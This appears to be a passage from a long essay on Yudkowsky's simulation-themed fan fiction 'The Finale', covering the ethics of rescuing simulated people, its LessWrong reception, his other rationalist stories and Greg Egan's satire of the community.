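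Infinity can even seem to remove the reason for rescuing anyone, a problem Bostrom raised in his paper "Infinite Ethics". If the world already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, one more rescue changes neither total, so someone who judges actions only by their effect on the totals has no reason to pull the woman out of the water.

The host can avoid this conclusion by looking at what its action changes. If it moves her to a beach, she lives instead of drowning and everyone else is as well off as before. This comparison needs no measure and no total. It still works if the host rescues infinitely many people, as long as some are better off and nobody is worse off. But it supports rescue only where the host can change what happens to the person in danger. Turchin's victims go through the same torture with or without his copies, so creating the copies can be justified only as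 creating good new lives.

### Whether a host may step in uninvited

Daniel Cliff constantly intervenes in Sapphire. To push the Phites towards language, he and his assistant destroy their main crops and offer new foods that take planning and cooperation to obtain. Several groups fail and die out. Before the project began, Daniel had tried to hire an AI researcher named Julie Dehghani, promising that she could intervene as much as she liked to reduce the suffering. She was appalled that he would inflict any. She told him that nobody deliberately caused the suffering in human evolution, but he would be choosing it. Her objection is close to Egan's own regret about the Autoverse in *Permutation City*.

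Daniel eventually gets his artificial intelligence, but the reviewer Kimberley Lundstrom, in a round-up of opinion in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), notes that the result is not what he expected. His example is a good reason to distrust hosts who meddle but a weak argument against rescue, because he starves the Phites for his own project, whereas a rescuer acts for the person in danger. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want to live, and a host can assume the same of a dying guest. It can then wake her somewhere safe, explain what has happened and let her decide whether to go on. She loses little by refusing at that point, but she has no choice if the host never asks her.

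Her consent means something only if the host has not arranged it in advance. Daniel assures Julie that his creatures will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because he can select for those traits. Creatures bred for gratitude would probably thank him even for the famines. A host that wants an honest answer must leave its guests' preferences alone and be willing to hear that they want nothing to do with it.

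Rescuing people at the moment of death also leaves the guest world undisturbed. The people there still see a death and hold a funeral, and they can keep explaining their world without a maker, as Egan's Lambertians do. Stopping a famine while it is happening would prevent far more pain, but it would change the history of everyone in that world, without their consent if the host never asks them. If the host notices the famine only a century later, it could go back to a saved copy of the world and prevent the crops from failing. But this would erase everyone born in the meantime unless the host gave them somewhere else to live.

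## How readers received the story and where it stands in rationalist fiction

"The Finale" is an early piece of rationalist fiction, a genre that developed around LessWrong. In these stories, the characters get out of trouble by reasoning that the reader can follow and check, and the author usually hopes to pass on an argument or a habit of thought. The comment thread under Yudkowsky's announcement is the main record of how readers responded to the story.

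In September 2026, Yudkowsky's LessWrong post announcing the story had 55 points (upvotes minus downvotes) and 107 comments. It ranks fifth by points and sixth by comments among his last nine posts of September 2009. "The Anthropic Trilemma", posted a week later, has 79 points and 235 comments. By the site's standards, the story did respectably but not exceptionally. Readers were well prepared for it, since other LessWrong posts that month dealt with quantum Russian roulette, personal identity and observers who come into being by chance.

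### The dispute over fan fiction

A few commenters took up the story's ideas, including one who described a tower of simulations with no last exit. Elsewhere in the thread, commenters discussed at length whether Yudkowsky should have written the story at all.

The discussion began when Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had given money to the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, set out how a possible donor might reason. The institute says that making advanced AI safe for humanity is insanely hard, and such problems take insane amounts of work. Yudkowsky has clearly spent a ridiculous amount of time on novels, comics and anime. Nobody has time for both, so the donor would conclude that he can't be working hard on AI and that there is no reason to fund him.

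The estimate of time is the weak step. Gwern guessed that the story might contain 120 references and that its author must have read or watched at least several times as many works. If the author knew 1,200 works and spent five hours on each, the total would be 6,000 hours, or about eight hours a week over fifteen years, which is ordinary for a hobby. Another reader made the same point, noting that he had eaten perhaps 100 kilograms of cheese in ten years without becoming a "cheese-swallowing python".

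Gwern then gave a better objection, though one reader complained that it was different from the earlier one. Gwern argued that even if the hobby did Yudkowsky no other harm, fan fiction has a dreadful reputation, and he should not advertise that he writes it when he is the public face of an institute that needs to look serious. As evidence, Gwern had asked a chat channel what fan fiction brought to mind, and the first answer was "creepy ideas about sexuality". One answer from one channel is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky had apologised for the low standing of crossovers in his own announcement, so he was evidently aware of the problem.

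Some readers thought the prejudice should be ignored. Another cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people want allies who will impress distant strangers, and can come to dislike an ally's embarrassing hobby even when they know the embarrassment is unfair. One reader recognised their own reaction to the story in his argument.

Yudkowsky's defenders liked what worried Gwern. One was considering a donation because Yudkowsky was so indifferent to status, and another thought that someone who hoped to fill the world with more fun should show people what he found fun. Even Gwern's imaginary donor admits to being entertained. The praise is more for Yudkowsky's spirit than for the story, and it is little evidence of whether the philosophy persuaded anyone.

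The worry returned with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which had a far larger audience. In a LessWrong discussion, *Author's note 119 shameless begging*, a reader who had enjoyed the serial feared that it made "a whole range of important beliefs look ridiculous by association" and advised Yudkowsky to make it obvious that writing it was not his day job. According to Yudkowsky, however, the serial had more than five million hits and became the most-reviewed Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet. Those figures show that the stigma had not kept readers away, though not what donors thought.

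### Reading it without the novels

On his fiction page, Yudkowsky tells newcomers to the Harry Potter serial that having read the first book or seen the first film helps but is not necessary. For "The Finale", he only names Vinge and Egan, without saying whether readers should know their work first.

Someone who has read neither novel can still follow the moral question, which requires only the idea of a person living inside a program. The comedy depends on more background knowledge. Ravna's views on simulations surprise only readers who remember her as a librarian with other concerns, and the story also refers to anime such as *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and *Oh My Goddess!* and to internet jokes of the time. Gwern doubted that any LessWrong reader could identify all the references. A newcomer will probably do better to read *Permutation City* first, since it supplies most of the philosophy.

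Critics have written very little about "The Finale". Gwern's *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* lists it by title, along with Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide". The LessWrong user Gvaerg asked whether there was any other fan fiction based on Egan or Vinge, which suggests that the story had not started a trend. No known later work draws on it.

### How Yudkowsky's other stories carry an argument

In Yudkowsky's earlier story "That Alien Message" (2008), the people of a simulated world work out what their hosts are like from very little data, and then break out. In "Three Worlds Collide" (early 2009), a human ship meets aliens who eat their own conscious children, and then a stronger species that intends to remove suffering from everyone it meets, with or without their consent. That story already raises the question of whether a powerful rescuer may step in uninvited, though it doesn't involve a simulation.

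That story made its readers do part of the reasoning. James Blair, a LessWrong commenter, quotes the passage where it splits into two endings. A character called the Confessor anaesthetises the Lord Pilot, and according to a note, this will become the "True Ending" only if someone suggests it in the comments in time.

*The Hero With A Thousand Chances*, which was online by August 2009, works as a riddle. A council summons a hero from another world to fight the Dust, an enemy unrelated to Egan's theory. The Dust grinds all structure into chaos and comes back in a new form after each defeat. Something always stops it, usually by absurd good luck, and the council believes that a hidden Counter-Force protects their world.

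The hero asks the council two odd questions: whether it knows if the things that make up matter are constantly splitting, and whether the Dust would destroy the world in a single breath. He notices that the Counter-Force prevents the end of the world but has never saved a child by nudging a pebble. Then he tells the council that the Counter-Force will not help them this time, or ever again.

He never gets to explain why, but the clues fit one answer. Suppose that history keeps branching and that each attack by the Dust destroys nine branches in ten. After ten attacks, one branch in ten billion is left. Everybody in it remembers ten miraculous victories in a row, but those victories don't improve their chance of surviving the eleventh attack, which is still one in ten. Any individual can also die in a victory, since a branch needs only enough survivors to remember it. Yudkowsky names the solution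 only in the last line, where "anthropic" is garbled as "ahntharhapik" in the hero's translated speech.

Readers disputed this solution. One compared the council to rats in an experiment that were fed thirty seconds after entering a cage, whatever they did. Each rat came to believe that its own trick, such as turning in circles, produced the food, just as the survivors credit their heroes. Another replied that the comparison goes too far, because the fraction of branches that survive depends on how well people fight. A third suggested that the council's branch might be the unlucky one, and that most branches had beaten the Dust for good and stopped summoning heroes. A fourth thought the most likely cause was an author. The council's history includes a hero who won because a hungry creature bit off his finger and fell into lava, and this reader argued that people in a world where *The Lord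 of the Rings* really happened should suspect that someone is writing it.

People have continued to cite this story in arguments for longer than they did "The Finale". LessWrong posts and comments still link to it, including a 2023 post on whether our own survival hides past dangers from us. This may be partly because it has a single idea that readers can state in a sentence and apply elsewhere, whereas "The Finale" has several.

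"The Finale" was Yudkowsky's first fan fiction, and he went on to write more. He says of one piece, based on the Japanese series about Haruhi Suzumiya, that he "should probably never do this again". His Harry Potter serial, begun in 2010, ran to 122 chapters. In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015*, one reader praised the ending for leaving its hero with work to do, and another asked what had become of Atlantis and the source of magic.

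### What exists in "Planecrash"

Yudkowsky returned to questions of what exists, and how much, in "Planecrash", also known as "Project Lawful", a very long story he began with a co-author in 2021. A man from dath ilan, an invented world with unusually competent institutions, arrives in a fantasy country whose government worships Hell. *Review Planecrash* describes a queen who tortures people and spends much of her time annoyed by how incompetent everyone around her is. The critic blakestacey quoted the review's praise for Yudkowsky's intelligent characters and replied that "intelligent" here means "insufferable". A more sympathetic reader, commenting on *Review Planecrash*, argued that the story teaches more through what happens to its characters than through their lectures.

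Another reader thought the review had left out one of the main subjects. The characters often discuss many worlds and "realityfluid", a word for how much reality a thing has, similar to a measure in mathematics. They also wonder whether their lives follow the conventions of fiction, much as the reader of *The Hero With A Thousand Chances* did about the council's world.

The same reader reports that "Planecrash" uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to argue that the past must have had a beginning, and admits to not seeing the connection. The theorem concerns first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" range over individual objects such as numbers. If a list of axioms in this logic is true of the counting numbers, it is also true of some larger collection with extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting up from zero. So no such list can pin down what "finitely many steps" means.

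The theorem is about descriptions, though, and a past with no beginning might exist even if no one can describe it uniquely. Proving that there was a first moment requires a further premise, perhaps that anything real must have a unique description. Ravna's certainty that her escapes will end has a similar gap, because she assumes that the number of hosts is finite.

When Yudkowsky reread Hieronym's fan fiction *To the Stars*, he noticed how much its "Governance" had shaped his picture of dath ilan's government.

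### Egan and his rationalist readers

Yudkowsky's admiration for Egan is well documented, but Egan has not returned it. In an early paper on AI, Yudkowsky wrote that a line from Egan's novel *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity", though a LessWrong reader says Yudkowsky took the line as an example of what should not happen.

Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) includes a rich man named Nate Caplan, who asks a scientist to upload him, and a "benevolent bootstrap project", which readers took for a parody of the Singularity Institute. The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes a reviewer who found the satire feeble and unlikely to hurt its targets much. Some of those targets were puzzled. One reader objected that Caplan is a ruthless millionaire who gets things done easily, while the real people struggle to write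 a few pages a day, and that many of them share Egan's fear of creating minds carelessly. According to that reader, Egan stopped revising the book in July 2009, two months before "The Finale" appeared, so the story cannot have provoked him.

Critics of the rationalist community enjoyed Egan's satire more. In the thread *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* on a forum hostile to rationalists, one participant was very glad that Egan was not a rationalist and recalled that Yudkowsky had called *Permutation City* his favourite science-fiction book.

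There is a real disagreement beneath the mockery. Egan believes humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being capable of abstract thought. His 1988 Amiga could run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, given enough time and floppy disks, and he suspects that a person with a very large notebook could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien had to say. Vinge's Powers contradict this view, so "The Finale" combines the fiction of two authors who disagree about how far minds can differ.

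LessWrong readers objected to Egan's comparison between a person with a notebook and a computer. They argued that speed matters when a faster mind is competing with you, and that if a notebook is all a human needs to understand a smarter mind, an ant with enough room for its scent trails should be able to understand us. The comparison is sound for ordinary computers, but it fails for infinite computing power because no notebook would let a person follow every step of a machine that finishes infinitely many.

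Egan's "Death and the Gorgon" appeared in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's*. A deputy named Ken chats to Sherlock, an AI assistant for police officers, as if it were a person, and his colleague Beth looks down on him for it. The story satirizes a movement much like effective altruism, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money. The LessWrong reply, *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, observes that Egan's 1990s novels used gadgets like Sherlock as background to a much stranger future, while this story seems to be set in the very near future.

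The reply also discusses a passing remark in the story about the universe turning out to be a simulation, which is probably a dig at Bostrom. It notes that Bostrom's argument is conditional. If future civilisations could simulate their ancestors, then either they won't want to, or we are probably in a simulation, because simulated histories would outnumber the original. One commenter said Egan deserved credit on this subject because *Permutation City* came out at least seven years before Bostrom's paper.
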